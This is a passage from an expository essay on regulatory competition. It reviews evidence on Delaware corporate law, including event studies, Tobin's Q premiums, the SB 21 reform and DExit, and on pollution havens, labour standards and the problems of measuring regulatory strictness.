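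Economists first looked for the premium with event studies. These measure the abnormal return, which is the difference between a company's share return around an announcement and the return economists would have expected given how the wider market moved. Most of the companies studied were moving to Delaware.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002), in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?*, reviewed eight such studies and considered six reasonably reliable. The earliest and most influential of the six, published by the law professor Roberta Romano in 1985, found an abnormal return of 4.18% across 150 companies. The latest and largest, by Heron and Lewellen in 1998, found −0.15% across 294. The average of the six, weighted by number of companies, is 1.16%, or 0.32% without Romano's study.

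Even a clear rise in share price would not show that investors preferred Delaware's law, because companies often move when something else is happening that could affect the price. In Romano's sample, 63 of the 150 companies were also pursuing mergers and acquisitions. Managers may also wait for good news before asking shareholders to vote.

Moving to another state can raise a firm's share price even when the new state's law is bad for shareholders. Suppose managers move the firm because they fear a takeover and want stronger defenses. The defenses alone would lower the share price by 1%, but investors also take the announcement as a sign that a bidder is interested, which raises the price by 3%, so the event study records a gain of 2%.

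Heron and Lewellen reduced this problem by excluding companies that announced other important news, such as a higher dividend, at the same time. They also separated the moves by motive. Share prices fell when companies said they were moving to defend against takeovers, and rose when they said they wanted to limit directors' liability. The second result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Cary's argument, since limits on liability also protect managers.

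A later study by Anderson and Manns, which Kahan describes, used mergers between Delaware companies and companies from other states. The purchased assets come under the corporate law of the buyer's state, so if investors valued Delaware law, mergers in which the Delaware company is the buyer should produce higher returns than those in which it is bought. Anderson and Manns found no detectable difference. Mergers happen for many reasons besides corporate law, which makes a small premium for Delaware law hard to detect, but the result does not support a large one.

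### The premium in Tobin's Q

In 2001 the law professor Robert Daines compared companies by Tobin's Q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. Researchers usually approximate that cost with the assets' book value, so a company with a Q of 1.5 is worth $1.50 to investors for every dollar of assets on its books.

Daines found that from 1981 to 1996, Delaware companies had a Tobin's Q about 5% higher than companies elsewhere, after allowing for differences such as size and type of business. He attributed the difference to Delaware's law, and supporters of competition between states took the finding as strong evidence for their view.

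Bebchuk and colleagues pointed out that the premium varied too much from year to year for the law to explain it. Daines estimated it at 12% in 1986 and 5% in 1987, then at 4% in 1991 and 12% in 1992, though Delaware did not transform its corporate law between those years. Neither of the smaller estimates was statistically significant.

The law professor Guhan Subramanian repeated the analysis with improved methods in a paper circulated in 2002 and published in 2004. He found a premium of 3% from 1991 to 1993 and 2% from 1994 to 1996, but none from 1997 on. He suggested that it disappeared because three companies had successfully defended themselves against hostile bids, which made investors more aware of how much freedom Delaware gave managers to refuse an offer. Bebchuk and colleagues doubted this, since Delaware law had largely allowed such refusals for years. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick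 even found that Delaware companies had a lower Q on average during the 1990s, after allowing for each company's own governance rules.

Fixed effects for each company are a stricter test, but they can't correct for when a company chooses to move. Suppose a company's Q is 1.2 for several years, rises to 1.5 because a new product sells well, and stays there. If the company moves to Delaware just after the rise, its average Q will be higher under Delaware law than before, and the fixed-effects estimate of the law's effect will include the effect of the product. This is a realistic worry because one of the event studies, by Bradley and Schipani, found that companies tended to move to Delaware after an unusual rise in their share price.

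### How selection can create a premium

A premium can appear even if Delaware's law has no effect on any firm. Suppose 100 high-value firms have a Q of 2 and 100 low-value firms have a Q of 1, and the high-value firms choose Delaware more often, perhaps because they use national law firms that recommend it.

| | Delaware | Other states |
|---|---:|---:|
| High-value firms (Q = 2) | 80 | 20 |
| Low-value firms (Q = 1) | 40 | 60 |
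| Average Q | 1.67 | 1.25 |

The average Q is (80 × 2 + 40 × 1) / 120, or 1.67, for Delaware firms and (20 × 2 + 60 × 1) / 80, or 1.25, for firms elsewhere. Delaware firms appear to be worth a third more, even though every firm would have the same Q in any state.

Selection can also explain why the premium rose and fell. If investors become less keen on the high-value firms and those firms' Q drops from 2 to 1.5, the Delaware average falls to 1.33 and the other average to 1.13. The premium shrinks from 33% to about 19%, even though no state has changed its law and no firm has moved.

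Controlling for company characteristics would solve this if researchers could measure every characteristic that matters. Bebchuk and Cohen (2003), in *Firms' Decisions Where to Incorporate*, found that larger and newer companies were more likely to choose Delaware. But Bebchuk and colleagues report that the available characteristics explained only 13% of the variation in that choice. They also argue that if Delaware added 3 or 5% to a company's value, the companies that incorporated elsewhere must have been unusual in some way to turn down such an easy gain.

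The low figure of 13% leaves room for selection, but it does not prove that selection created the premium. Unmeasured influences distort the comparison only if they are also related to company value. Robert Anderson's research, which Kahan cites, found that the choice of law firm was one of the most important influences on where private companies incorporated. If founders picked their lawyers more or less at random, this influence would cause little distortion and might even provide a useful instrument. But if ambitious founders tend to hire national law firms, that pattern would create a premium, just as in the table.

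When firms choose their regulator, a researcher who compares firms under strict and lax regulators is also comparing firms that wanted strict regulation with firms that did not. The same problem arises when AI developers choose where to locate.

### Why a real premium would not settle the dispute

Even if Delaware's law caused the premium, states could still be racing to the bottom. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that competition could push every state to protect managers too much, while Delaware still offered shareholders a slightly better deal than the rest.

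Suppose shares in a typical company would be worth $100 each if states did not compete. Competition leads every state to make takeovers harder, which costs shareholders $10 a share. Delaware also has a specialist court and a large body of past rulings, which are worth $4 a share. Shares are then worth $94 in Delaware and $90 elsewhere. A study of companies' values would correctly find that Delaware adds about 4%, but even shareholders in Delaware companies are $6 a share worse off than they would be without the competition.

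Some of Delaware's advantage comes from its popularity. Lawyers and investors already know its law, and a steady flow of cases keeps clarifying it. Kahan cites an estimate by Sarath Sanga that most of the growth in Delaware's market share after legal changes in 1985 and 1986 came from these network benefits. The estimate is uncertain, because Delaware's law kept changing and companies may have expected the growth. But if it is roughly right, companies may prefer Delaware for reasons that have little to do with how well its rules protect shareholders.

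No comparison of Delaware with Ohio can test link 5, because both states' laws developed under the same competition.

### Whether companies reward laws that harm shareholders

Bebchuk and Cohen asked which laws attract companies, rather than comparing share values. They studied statutes that make hostile takeovers harder. In a hostile takeover, a bidder buys a company against its managers' wishes and often replaces them, so managers have an obvious reason to like these statutes, but shareholders usually don't. Among the studies that Bebchuk and colleagues cite, one by Karpoff and Malatesta found that share prices fell by an average of about 0.3% on the first news of 40 such laws.

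Bebchuk and Cohen used data on public companies at the end of 1999. California, which had no standard antitakeover statutes, kept the incorporations of only 22% of the companies headquartered there, while Minnesota kept 75% and Indiana 70%. After allowing for other differences, Bebchuk and Cohen estimated that a state with all the standard statutes would keep 49% of its local companies, compared with 23% for a state with none. They also found no sign that companies avoided Massachusetts, Ohio or Pennsylvania, whose statutes had done the most damage to share prices.

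This is better evidence on the Delaware effect than the premium is, because it links a law that hurts shareholders to a state's success in attracting companies. However, causation could also run the other way. Managers lobby their home states for protection from takeovers, and a state with many locally incorporated companies has more managers who would benefit from such a law.

Later studies also disagree. According to Kahan, Eldar and Magnolfi found that existing public companies were less likely to incorporate in states with strong antitakeover laws. Kahan himself studied companies selling shares to the public for the first time. He found that the quality of the courts and the flexibility of state law mattered, and that antitakeover statutes had no significant effect once he controlled for both. He adds that the statutes should make little difference, because companies can use a "poison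 pill" to protect themselves from hostile bidders even without a statute. The evidence that companies prefer states with antitakeover laws is therefore suggestive but far from conclusive.

### Whether states compete at all

Around 2001, Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar concluded that only Delaware was making a serious effort to attract incorporations, although both sides of the original debate had assumed that many states were competing. Most states had little to gain from more incorporations, because they charged companies either a low flat tax or a tax based on business done in the state, which applied wherever the company was incorporated. No other state had built a specialist court to match Delaware's.

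Bebchuk and Hamdani reached a similar conclusion from data on where companies incorporated. Nearly all public companies that did not incorporate in Delaware incorporated in their home state. Of the companies that incorporated outside their home state, about 85% chose Delaware. Delaware had attracted 216 Fortune 500 companies from other states, while every other state had attracted fewer than 10.

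The two pairs disagreed about why rival states had stayed out. Bebchuk and Hamdani thought the rivals couldn't win. If a small state wrote a better law, Delaware could copy it before many companies had moved, and the challenger's work would be wasted. Kahan and Kamar gave more weight to politics. A state that wanted a court like Delaware's might have to amend its constitution and overcome opposition from local lawyers, and most legislatures had probably never considered it seriously. Kahan therefore thought competition could emerge if a state's politics changed. Romano disagreed with both pairs and maintained that several states were already competing.

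If Delaware had no active rivals, links 3 and 4 barely operated and there was no race in the strict sense. The Delaware effect could still exist, because companies can choose among different laws even if no state wrote its law to attract them.

Nevada was a partial exception. The law professor Michal Barzuza presented evidence that Nevada sought and attracted companies that wanted very lax law. In 2003, Nevada raised its maximum franchise tax from $85 to $11,100, which gave it more reason to compete. According to Kahan, the state attracted 6 to 7% of companies that incorporated outside their home state.

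Selection makes it hard to tell how much harm Nevada's law does. Managers who expect lawsuits have the most to gain from protection against them. If companies in Nevada had more accounting problems than companies in Delaware, the law might have encouraged bad behavior, or companies with problems might have chosen Nevada. Selection would exaggerate the harm here, whereas in the Tobin's Q example it exaggerated the benefit of Delaware's law.

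### Delaware loosens its law

Competition became much more visible after January 2024, when a Delaware court struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. According to EIN Presswire's *Is "DExit" real?*, the court held that Musk had controlled the negotiations over his pay although he owned only 21.9% of the shares, so the deal had to pass a demanding test of fairness. Tesla and SpaceX, which Musk also runs, later moved their incorporation from Delaware to Texas.

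Delaware responded in March 2025 by passing SB 21. Khoo and Tallarita (2025), in *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, call it the most significant rewriting of the state's corporate law in more than half a century. Previously, a deal in which a controlling shareholder had a conflict of interest escaped the fairness test only if both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders approved it. Under SB 21, approval by either group is enough, unless the controlling shareholder is buying out the others. Nobody with less than a third of the votes now counts as a controlling shareholder, a threshold well above Musk's 21.9%. The law also gives shareholders less access to company records, which they often need to build a case.

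The motive is unusually well documented. According to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Enacts Significant Changes to Delaware General Corporation Law*, the governor asked for a bill within weeks to preserve Delaware's status while companies were leaving, and he signed it 36 days after its introduction. Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended SB 21 for the state, also lists franchise revenue among supporters' reasons. This is direct evidence for link 3, the kind that regressions on labor rights or factory inspections rarely provide.

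The evidence for link 4 is also stronger than before. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The State of US Reincorporations* reports that Delaware, Nevada and Texas each passed laws to attract or keep companies. Texas created a specialist business court and let companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, that a shareholder must own to sue on the company's behalf. A&O Shearman's *Beyond DExit* (2026) reports that in 2026 a federal court applied the new rule and dismissed a Southwest Airlines shareholder's suit over the end of the airline's free checked bags. The shareholder owned 100 shares and had bought them before the rule existed.

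Still, three states acting at about the same time doesn't show how much each responded to the others. Some supporters of SB 21 believed that Delaware's courts had allowed too much litigation and might have wanted a change even if no company had left. The speed of the bill and the governor's stated purpose suggest that competition at least made the change happen sooner.

Delaware's Supreme Court upheld SB 21 on February 27, 2026, removing the main legal threat to the law. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, the court ruled that the law did not unconstitutionally limit the powers of the state's business court or take away existing claims.

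### How many companies left

The number of departures was small compared with the reaction to them. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) found that Delaware lost 11 more large public companies than it gained from the start of 2024 to mid-2025, after a net gain of four in the previous two years. Mondaq's *Insight* counted about 60 public companies that had changed their place of incorporation since January 2024. About half had left Delaware, mostly for Nevada, and about 30% had moved to Delaware, including five from Nevada.

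Public companies are also only part of Delaware's business. *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) estimates that private companies supply about two-thirds of Delaware's revenue from incorporations, and *Reassessing "DExit"* (Saul Ewing) reports that new incorporations there grew in 2025. Delaware changed its law before it had lost much income. The governments described in earlier sections sometimes did the same when they overestimated how many factories would leave.

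Counts of new public companies need similar care. Delaware was home to 57 of the 200 companies that first sold shares to the public in the first half of 2026, according to the law professor Ben Edwards's *IPOs* (2026), compared with its usual share of over 80%. However, 112 of the 200 were shell companies formed to buy other businesses, which Analysis Group's earlier figures may not have covered in the same way. The Cayman Islands was home to 109 of the 200, while Texas and Nevada had little to do with Delaware's low total.

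The companies that moved often had a powerful shareholder. Dell's move from Delaware to Texas won 97% approval in June 2026, as Revell (2026) reports in *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas*. The figure is weak evidence of what ordinary shareholders wanted, because Michael Dell and the investment firm Silver Lake had enough votes to pass the proposal by themselves. The bank Texas Capital Bancshares put a similar proposal to its shareholders in April and lost after the two main firms that advise investors on how to vote opposed it.

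This fits the founder example, in which the shareholder vote protects outside investors only if they can outvote the person who gains. It also supports Chekroun (2026), who expects Delaware to remain the main home of public companies while Nevada and Texas serve companies with controlling shareholders. New competitors did appear, as Kahan had said they could, and Delaware responded quickly, as Bebchuk and Hamdani had predicted.

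### Who lost from SB 21

Khoo and Tallarita used an event study to test whether SB 21 harmed shareholders. They compared the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest American companies incorporated elsewhere. Around February 18, 2025, the first trading day after the bill became public, the Delaware companies' shares did 1.4% worse, after allowing for differences such as size and profitability.

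The losses were larger where a powerful shareholder had more to gain. Among Delaware companies, those with a voting block above 15% lost 1.5% relative to the rest. Those with two classes of shares, which usually give founders extra votes, lost 2.3% relative to those with one. Share prices had hardly reacted a few months earlier, when a Delaware court confirmed the stricter rule requiring both approvals, so investors do not seem to have considered that rule a burden.

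*Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), by the economists Tiago Duarte-Silva and Aaron Dolgoff, gives the opposite answer. They compared Delaware companies in the S&P 500 with the index's other members from the bill's introduction to its signing and found no difference. Delaware companies with two share classes also did no worse than other Delaware companies.

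Their test was less able to detect a loss. They acknowledge that it lacked the usual controls. The test covered about five weeks, during which unrelated news could easily have hidden the effect. If the gap between the two groups typically moves by 0.3% a day for unrelated reasons, it will typically drift by about 1.5% over 25 trading days (0.3 × √25), which is as large as the loss Khoo and Tallarita found. The S&P 500 also leaves out smaller companies, where a controlling shareholder may be more of a danger.

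Khoo and Tallarita's result is more persuasive, but it depends on a single date, and Delaware companies differ from others in the same ways that made the premium misleading. If investors turned against young technology companies that week, Delaware companies would have fallen further even without SB 21. Technology companies also often have two share classes, so comparing companies within Delaware only partly solves the problem. The result is convincing to the extent that similar companies with two share classes outside Delaware did not also fall.

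Event studies of the recent moves are less informative. The SMU Cox Corporate Governance Initiative's *Cross-firm empirical evidence*, an online tracker that is not peer-reviewed, found an average abnormal return of −0.22% across 47 announcements. The published p-value implies a 95% interval from about −1.1% to 0.6%, so the data are compatible with a meaningful loss or a modest gain.

A fall in share prices also doesn't show that SB 21 reduced total wealth. Suppose a controlling shareholder owns 40% of a company worth $100 million, and the looser law lets him take $5 million from it. The share price falls by 5%, so the other shareholders lose $3 million. He takes $5 million but loses $2 million on his own shares, so he gains $3 million. An event study would measure a 5% loss, even though the other shareholders' loss equals his gain.

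Looser rules can also cause a real loss. *What Europe Can Learn from the Law Economics of Delaware SB 21* (2026) argues that investors who expect controlling shareholders to take money will charge companies more for capital, which reduces the companies' value. It adds that some controlling shareholders benefit everyone, because they can pursue a good long-term plan while the stock market is impatient. Looser rules may help companies with such shareholders and hurt others, and an average return combines both effects.

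Researchers therefore have to decide whose losses count before they can test link 5. Share prices measure the effect on outside shareholders well, but they can rise when a rule shifts losses onto lenders, workers or customers. Delaware's critics and defenders agreed that the law should serve shareholders, so they had a common measure even when they disagreed about the result.

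## Why the measured races were weaker than theory predicted

In theory, standards should fall wherever firms can move and governments compete for them. In practice, researchers found modest relocation, few cuts in written rules, and governments matching each other's standards only in some places. Competition may have been weak, for instance because compliance was cheap or factories couldn't move. Researchers may also have underestimated it by measuring strictness badly or missing the kind of cut that governments were making.

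### Compliance costs beside other costs

The most common explanation for why so little industry relocated is that environmental rules cost too little to matter. In *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining*, Shapiro and Walker (2015) report that American manufacturers spent about half a percent of their sales on pollution abatement. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) estimate the cost at about 1% of what the average industry spent on materials between 1978 and 1992.

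Wages are a far larger expense than pollution abatement. They made up about 40% of value added in Ederington and colleagues' data, compared with the 1.22% that Levinson and Taylor found for abatement. So a country where equally productive workers cost about 3% less would save the average firm as much as a country with no pollution rules.

Shapiro and Walker estimated that American manufacturers behaved as if they paid a pollution tax averaging about 1% of their production costs. The figure ranged from 0.1% to 4.8% across sectors and was highest for basic metals and for mineral products such as cement. If low costs made an effect hard to detect in most industries, it should be easier to detect in these two sectors.

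Ederington and colleagues found that a one-point rise in abatement costs had a smaller rather than larger effect on trade in industries where those costs were already high, although the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Low abatement costs can still explain why there was little relocation overall, because a small rise in costs gives few firms a reason to move, but not why the most heavily regulated industries seemed to respond least.

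### Footloose and immobile industries

Ederington and colleagues found a better explanation in how footloose each industry is, meaning how cheaply it can move. They measured this by the cost of shipping the product, the value of the industry's buildings relative to its sales, and how tightly its plants cluster. Cement makers, for example, have expensive plants and a heavy product, so they stay near their customers.

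The table gives the estimated rise in net imports, as a percentage of the industry's shipments, when abatement costs as a share of materials costs rise by one percentage point. The article's text describes these changes as decreases, but the coefficients are positive, which means they are increases.

| Type of industry | Rise in net imports (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Hard to move on all three measures | 0.2 |
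| Median on all three | 0.96 |
| Footloose on all three | 1.5 |

Most of the difference came from the cost of plants. It was the only one of the three measures that stayed significant when the model included them all. In a model that ignored mobility, the estimate was 0.20 and not significant, about the same as the estimate for the immobile industries alone.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose abatement costs rise by 2 points for cement and 0.2 points for toys, which are easy to make elsewhere. Net imports rise by 0.2 points for cement and 0.3 points for toys. Net imports rise with costs in both industries, but the rise per point of cost is 15 times as large for toys. A researcher who uses fixed effects for industries and years, however, compares the changes in the two industries. Costs rose by 1.8 points more for cement, while net imports rose by 0.1 points less, so the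 estimated slope is about −0.06. Strict rules appear to reduce net imports because costs rose most for cement, which can't easily relocate.

Governments also have less incentive to race because relaxing their pollution rules would attract few factories. Industries with high pollution-control costs mostly can't move, and those that can move easily would save little on pollution control by doing so. The exceptions are industries that are both dirty and mobile, such as the battery recyclers that moved work to Mexico.

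Averaging across trading partners hides differences too. Most American trade in this period was with other rich countries, where rules were also fairly strict. Ederington and colleagues found that higher abatement costs raised net imports from countries outside the OECD, but not from its members. When they instead divided countries by a ranking of environmental strictness, the estimate for countries with weak rules was less than half as large and no longer significant. The evidence for a difference between rich and poor partners is therefore stronger than for one between strict and lax partners.

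### Why heavy industry stayed in rich countries

Countries with strict environmental rules tend to be good places for heavy industry. Grether and de Melo cite a comparison by Mani and Wheeler of the five dirtiest American manufacturing industries with the five cleanest. The dirty industries used 40% less labor, twice as much capital per unit of output and three times as much energy. Rich countries have plenty of capital and expensive labor, which suits steel and chemicals better than clothing. They also have stricter rules. Across 145 countries, Dasgupta and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.8 between income per person and environmental performance or policy.

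So the two influences have opposite effects. If strict rules add $10 to the cost of a ton of steel in a rich country but cheaper capital saves $30, the steelworks stays, even though the rules have made the country less attractive.

The explanation works well for the broad pattern of world trade but less well for competition between two American states or two poor clothing exporters. These rivals have similar amounts of capital, so a small difference in rules could decide where a firm goes.

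### When a large market pulls standards up

Competition can also spread strict rules. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*, using car exhaust as his main example. Congress let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country, and later let other states adopt California's limits in place of the federal ones. Carmakers could not avoid the rules by moving their factories, because the limits applied to every new car sold in the state.

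Suppose a carmaker can meet California's limit for an extra $100 per car, and making a separate, dirtier version for other states would cost $30 million a year. If it sells 200,000 cars a year in those states, making them all meet the limit would cost $20 million, so it builds every car to California's standard. It then has little reason to oppose the same limit elsewhere, and may support it if its rivals would find it harder to meet. Vogel found that German carmakers, who already built cleaner cars for the American market, supported stricter European limits that French and Italian makers resisted. A carmaker that sold 500,000 cars a year in other states would save money by making two versions, so the effect depends on these costs as well as the size of the strict market.

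The mechanism is strongest for rules about products. A rule about how a factory operates doesn't bind a foreign producer, and buyers usually can't tell from a sheet of steel how much smoke the mill released. California's limits also spread partly because federal law allowed other states to copy them, a condition that many strict markets lack.

Labor standards are a harder test because they concern how goods are made. In *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009) found that among 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002, those that exported to places with strong legal protection for unions tended to have stronger labor laws themselves. The relationship was weaker for labor practices, which fits Davies and Vadlamannati's suggestion that governments keep good laws for appearances. But the causation could also run the other way, if buyers in countries with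 strong unions prefer suppliers with better labor records.

### Rising demand for protection

People tend to want cleaner air as they grow richer, which can raise standards despite competitive pressure to lower them. In the two-state reaction function from the first section, each state's standard equals a domestic term plus half of its rival's standard. If higher incomes raise both domestic terms from 5 to 6, both standards rise from 10 to 12. Each state would still follow a cut by the other, but an observer sees only increases.

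The economist David Wheeler, whose work Grether and de Melo cite, found that airborne particle pollution was falling quickly in Brazil, China and Mexico, all of which were growing fast and receiving large amounts of foreign investment. He also found that poor communities often punished dangerous polluters even where formal rules were weak or absent. Falling pollution is hard to reconcile with a general collapse of standards, though it doesn't prove that the rules became stricter.

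### Cleaner production of the same goods

Shapiro and Walker (2018) report in *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining* that emissions of the most common air pollutants from American manufacturing fell by 60% between 1990 and 2008, although output grew. If the country had simply sent its dirtiest factories abroad, the mix of goods it made should have become much cleaner.

Economists test this by dividing pollution into three parts. Total pollution *Z* is

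*Z* = *X* × Σ*κₛeₛ*

where *X* is total output, *κₛ* is product *s*'s share of that output, and *eₛ* is the pollution released per dollar of the product. A change in *X* is the scale effect, a change in the shares is the composition effect, and a change in pollution per dollar is the technique effect. Moving a dirty industry abroad would normally appear as composition, and fitting filters to its chimneys as technique.

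Shapiro and Walker did this for 1,440 products, a breakdown fine enough to separate steel wire from cold-rolled sheet. They calculated that if pollution per dollar had stayed at its 1990 level for each product, nitrogen oxide emissions would have risen by 20 to 30%, whether or not the calculation included changes in the product mix. Actual emissions fell by almost 50%, so technique accounts for essentially all of the fall.

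*Technology, International Trade, and Pollution from US Manufacturing* (Levinson, 2009) also found that most of the decline came from changes in production. Part of the decline came from a cleaner mix of goods, but rising net imports of polluting goods explained only a small share of that part. According to Brink News' *Upending Conventional Wisdom on Pollution, Trade and the Race to the Bottom*, the World Bank reported in 2019 that American imports were shifting away from polluting goods even faster than American production was.

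The decomposition doesn't explain why production became cleaner, so Shapiro and Walker built a model to separate the effects of regulation from those of productivity and trade. They expressed all the overlapping pollution rules as a single implied tax on emissions. With each change measured as the new level divided by the old, the change in this tax equals the change in the number of firms entering the industry, multiplied by the change in wages and divided by the change in pollution. If entry and wages stay the same and pollution falls by 60%, the implied tax rises to 2.5 times its old level (1 ÷ 0.4).

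They estimated that the implied tax more than doubled and that this accounted for most of the fall in emissions. If foreign competition had changed as it did and everything else had stayed at its 1990 level, nitrogen oxide emissions would have fallen by only about 5% by 2008.

Any fall in pollution that the model doesn't otherwise explain, such as one caused by the invention of a cheaper filter, can be counted as an effect of regulation. Shapiro and Walker ran two checks for this. After a trading program for nitrogen oxides began in 2003, the implied tax rose by about 230% in the industries and states it covered, relative to others. For carbon dioxide, which was mostly unregulated, the implied tax fell by about 4% over the whole period. A general improvement in energy efficiency would have reduced carbon dioxide too, so the second check rules out that explanation. It doesn't rule out cheaper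 filters, which remove nitrogen oxides but not carbon dioxide.

If the estimate is roughly right, American air rules became much stricter while trade was expanding, which is direct evidence against a race to the bottom in those rules. The evidence on relocation is less complete. Moving dirty industry abroad clearly wasn't the main reason for cleaner air, but some industries, such as battery recycling, could still have left because they are too small to show up in a national total.

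The technique effect can also include some relocation. If the dirtier of two mills making the same steel sheet closes and imports replace its output, average pollution per dollar falls, and the calculation counts this as cleaner technique. The same happens if a factory still assembles a product but starts buying its dirtiest component from abroad. Shapiro and Walker thought such changes were unlikely to explain much of the effect, because finer product categories gave almost the same result as broad ones. That is reasonable evidence, although even 1,440 product categories are too few to separate every stage of production.

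### Measurement error

Poor measurement can also make a race look weak when it was strong. When a measure of strictness contains random errors, the estimated slope shrinks toward zero, which statisticians call attenuation. The estimated slope equals the true slope multiplied by the share of the measure's variation that is real. If half of the variation is error, a true slope of 0.5 will appear as 0.25.

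Adding fixed effects to avoid one bias can increase the bias from measurement error. Suppose lasting differences between states contribute 9 units of variance to a measure, real changes over time contribute 1, and errors that vary from year to year contribute another 1. In a comparison across states, 10 of the 11 units are real. Fixed effects remove the 9 units from lasting differences, so only 1 of the remaining 2 is real.

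Errors in abatement cost data can be large. In the data that Ederington and colleagues used, one industry's abatement costs jumped to as much as 62% of its total costs, apparently because of a mistake in matching old industry codes to new ones. Their results were highly sensitive to eight such observations out of 3,826, which they excluded.

Random error in measuring strictness can't explain every weak result, though. In a simple regression, such error alone shrinks the estimated effect without reversing its sign, so it can't explain why strict rules seem to reduce imports in some estimates. Measurement errors shared across several governments can even make a race appear where there is none, as may have happened when human-rights reports became more thorough.

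### Cuts that researchers did not count

A legal minimum also hides competition. Suppose ten states would each like to match half of any cut by their rivals, but six are already at the federal minimum and can't go lower. The average response is then 0.2 of the rivals' cut instead of 0.5. That average is accurate while the minimum is in force, but it badly understates how much of a cut the states would match without one.

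Governments can also compete without changing the rule. Suppose a pollution limit costs a factory $5 million a year and the state gives it a tax break of the same amount. The limit remains in force and the survey of abatement costs still records $5 million, but the limit no longer gives the company a reason to move the factory. A study of the limit alone would miss this. Fredriksson, List and Millimet raised this problem with tracking one policy at a time.

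### The problem of regulatory chill

Regulatory chill is the hardest of these possibilities to test because researchers have no rollbacks to count. Taylor uses the term "environmental dumping" for rules that are weaker than they would be without strategic behavior by governments. By that definition, a government can be dumping even if it tightens its rules every year.

Researchers can estimate what a government would have done without competition by comparing its treatment of exposed and sheltered industries. Suppose it raises the standard for power plants, which have to stay near their customers, from 10 to 14, but raises the standard for steelworks only from 10 to 11. If voters wanted equal increases, fear of competition held the steel standard down by three points. But if steelworks are more expensive to clean up, the government might have raised their standard less even without competition.

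Records of abandoned proposals can help show whether officials gave up a rule for fear of losing companies. A draft rule shows what officials were considering, and letters or testimony may show that they dropped it after a company threatened to leave. Even then, they may have dropped it because they learned that it wouldn't work.

None of the broad studies of pollution or labor rules, including Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's test of labor practices, solved this problem. The clearest evidence of chill is still the "No More Stringent" laws that many American states passed.

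### Publication bias

Journals may prefer significant results. Suppose the true effect is 0.1 and every study has a standard error of 0.1. If journals publish only significant positive estimates, the published average will be about 0.25. This bias would make races look stronger than they were, so it can't explain why they looked weak.

The opposite bias is possible if editors found it more interesting that strict rules seemed harmless. But economists published many null results on pollution havens and then treated them as a puzzle. Ederington and colleagues wrote that, because the logic behind the effects seemed sound, researchers kept looking for reasons why they were hard to detect. Such a search tends to end when an effect appears, which is a reason to be careful with the later positive findings too.

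A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, can test whether methods explain the disagreement. Jeppesen, List and Folmer's meta-analysis of research on where new plants open, *Environmental Regulations and New Plant Location Decisions* (2002), found that the estimates depended heavily on researchers' choices of data and method. That supports the methodological explanations for link 2. It provides little evidence about link 4, because the combined studies measured how firms responded to rules, not how governments responded to each other.

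### Which explanations fit which literature

The evidence suggests that the race to the bottom in pollution rules really was weak in most industries. Dirty plants were hard to move, rich countries kept other advantages, and public demand pushed rules upward. The implied tax on American emissions rose too much for measurement error alone to be hiding a general decline. Two serious doubts remain. Competition may have discouraged governments from adopting stricter rules, an effect called regulatory chill, and rules may have fallen if there had been no federal minimums.

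Low costs are a less convincing explanation for why races in labor standards looked weak, because wages are a large share of value added and stronger unions can raise them. Clothing factories are also easier to move than steelworks. How researchers measure labor practices and choose each country's rivals therefore matters more. Those choices changed the results, so researchers can't yet tell from the labor studies whether the race was weak or the studies failed to detect it.

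In corporate law, a company can change its state of incorporation by filing papers, so immobility and high moving costs can't explain a weak race. The lack of active rivals to Delaware is a much better explanation for the years before 2024. It is also the easiest of these conditions to change, because a legislature can enter the competition within a single session, as Texas did.

Even a precise null result for a whole economy can miss a race in one industry. Suppose a country has 20 equally large industries, and governments match 60% of their rivals' cuts in one and none in the others. On average they match 3%, a slope of 0.03. A study with a standard error of 0.02 would report no significant matching, even though governments were in a serious race over one industry. American surface mining, where states followed their competitors down but not up, may be a real example.

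Researchers can address this by testing the exposed industry separately, but they need to choose it in advance, on grounds such as low moving costs and close competitors. If they instead test all 20 industries at the usual 5% level and none is racing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to be, assuming the tests are independent.

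## Measuring strictness, from pollution rules to AI safety

Every test of a race to the bottom needs a measure of strictness, and researchers often disagreed because they had chosen different measures. Brunel and Levinson (2016) argue in *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations* that measuring strictness is mainly a conceptual problem, though many researchers had treated it as a matter of collecting better data. They name four obstacles: multidimensionality, simultaneity, industrial composition and capital vintage.

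### Four obstacles in pollution rules

One number can't capture rules about many different things, a problem called multidimensionality. Researchers can study American air rules by comparing counties, as Greenstone did. But regulators set water-pollution limits plant by plant, so there are far fewer studies of water rules, according to *Environmental regulations and business decisions*.

A state's rank for strictness can depend on how a researcher weights its air and water rules. Suppose state A scores 9 for air and 3 for water, while state B scores 5 and 6. A has the higher average, 6 to 5.5, if the two scores count equally, but B has the higher average, 5.7 to 5, if water counts double.

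The OECD built a composite index of this kind, covering most of its members from the 1990s to 2012. *Measuring Environmental Policy Stringency in OECD Countries* reports that the index correlates well with other measures, such as surveys of how strict people think the rules are. That supports the index's broad rankings, but not necessarily its weights, because if some countries are strict about nearly everything, almost any weights will produce a high correlation.

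Smarzynska and Wei's study of multinationals in former communist countries used separate measures for participation in environmental treaties, the strength of air and water standards, and actual reductions in emissions, which avoided the need to weight them (Regout 2018, *Trade liberalization and the environment*). Readers can check whether the answer depends on the measure.

Simultaneity is the two-way causation from the harbor example, in which pollution led to the strict rule. Suppose a smoggy city adopts a strict limit and its pollution falls from 100 to 70, while a rural county with no limit has pollution of 20. A researcher who measured strictness by clean air would rank the county as far stricter than the city.

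Industrial composition is the same problem that affects the abatement-cost surveys, where average costs depend on the mix of industries as well as on the rules.

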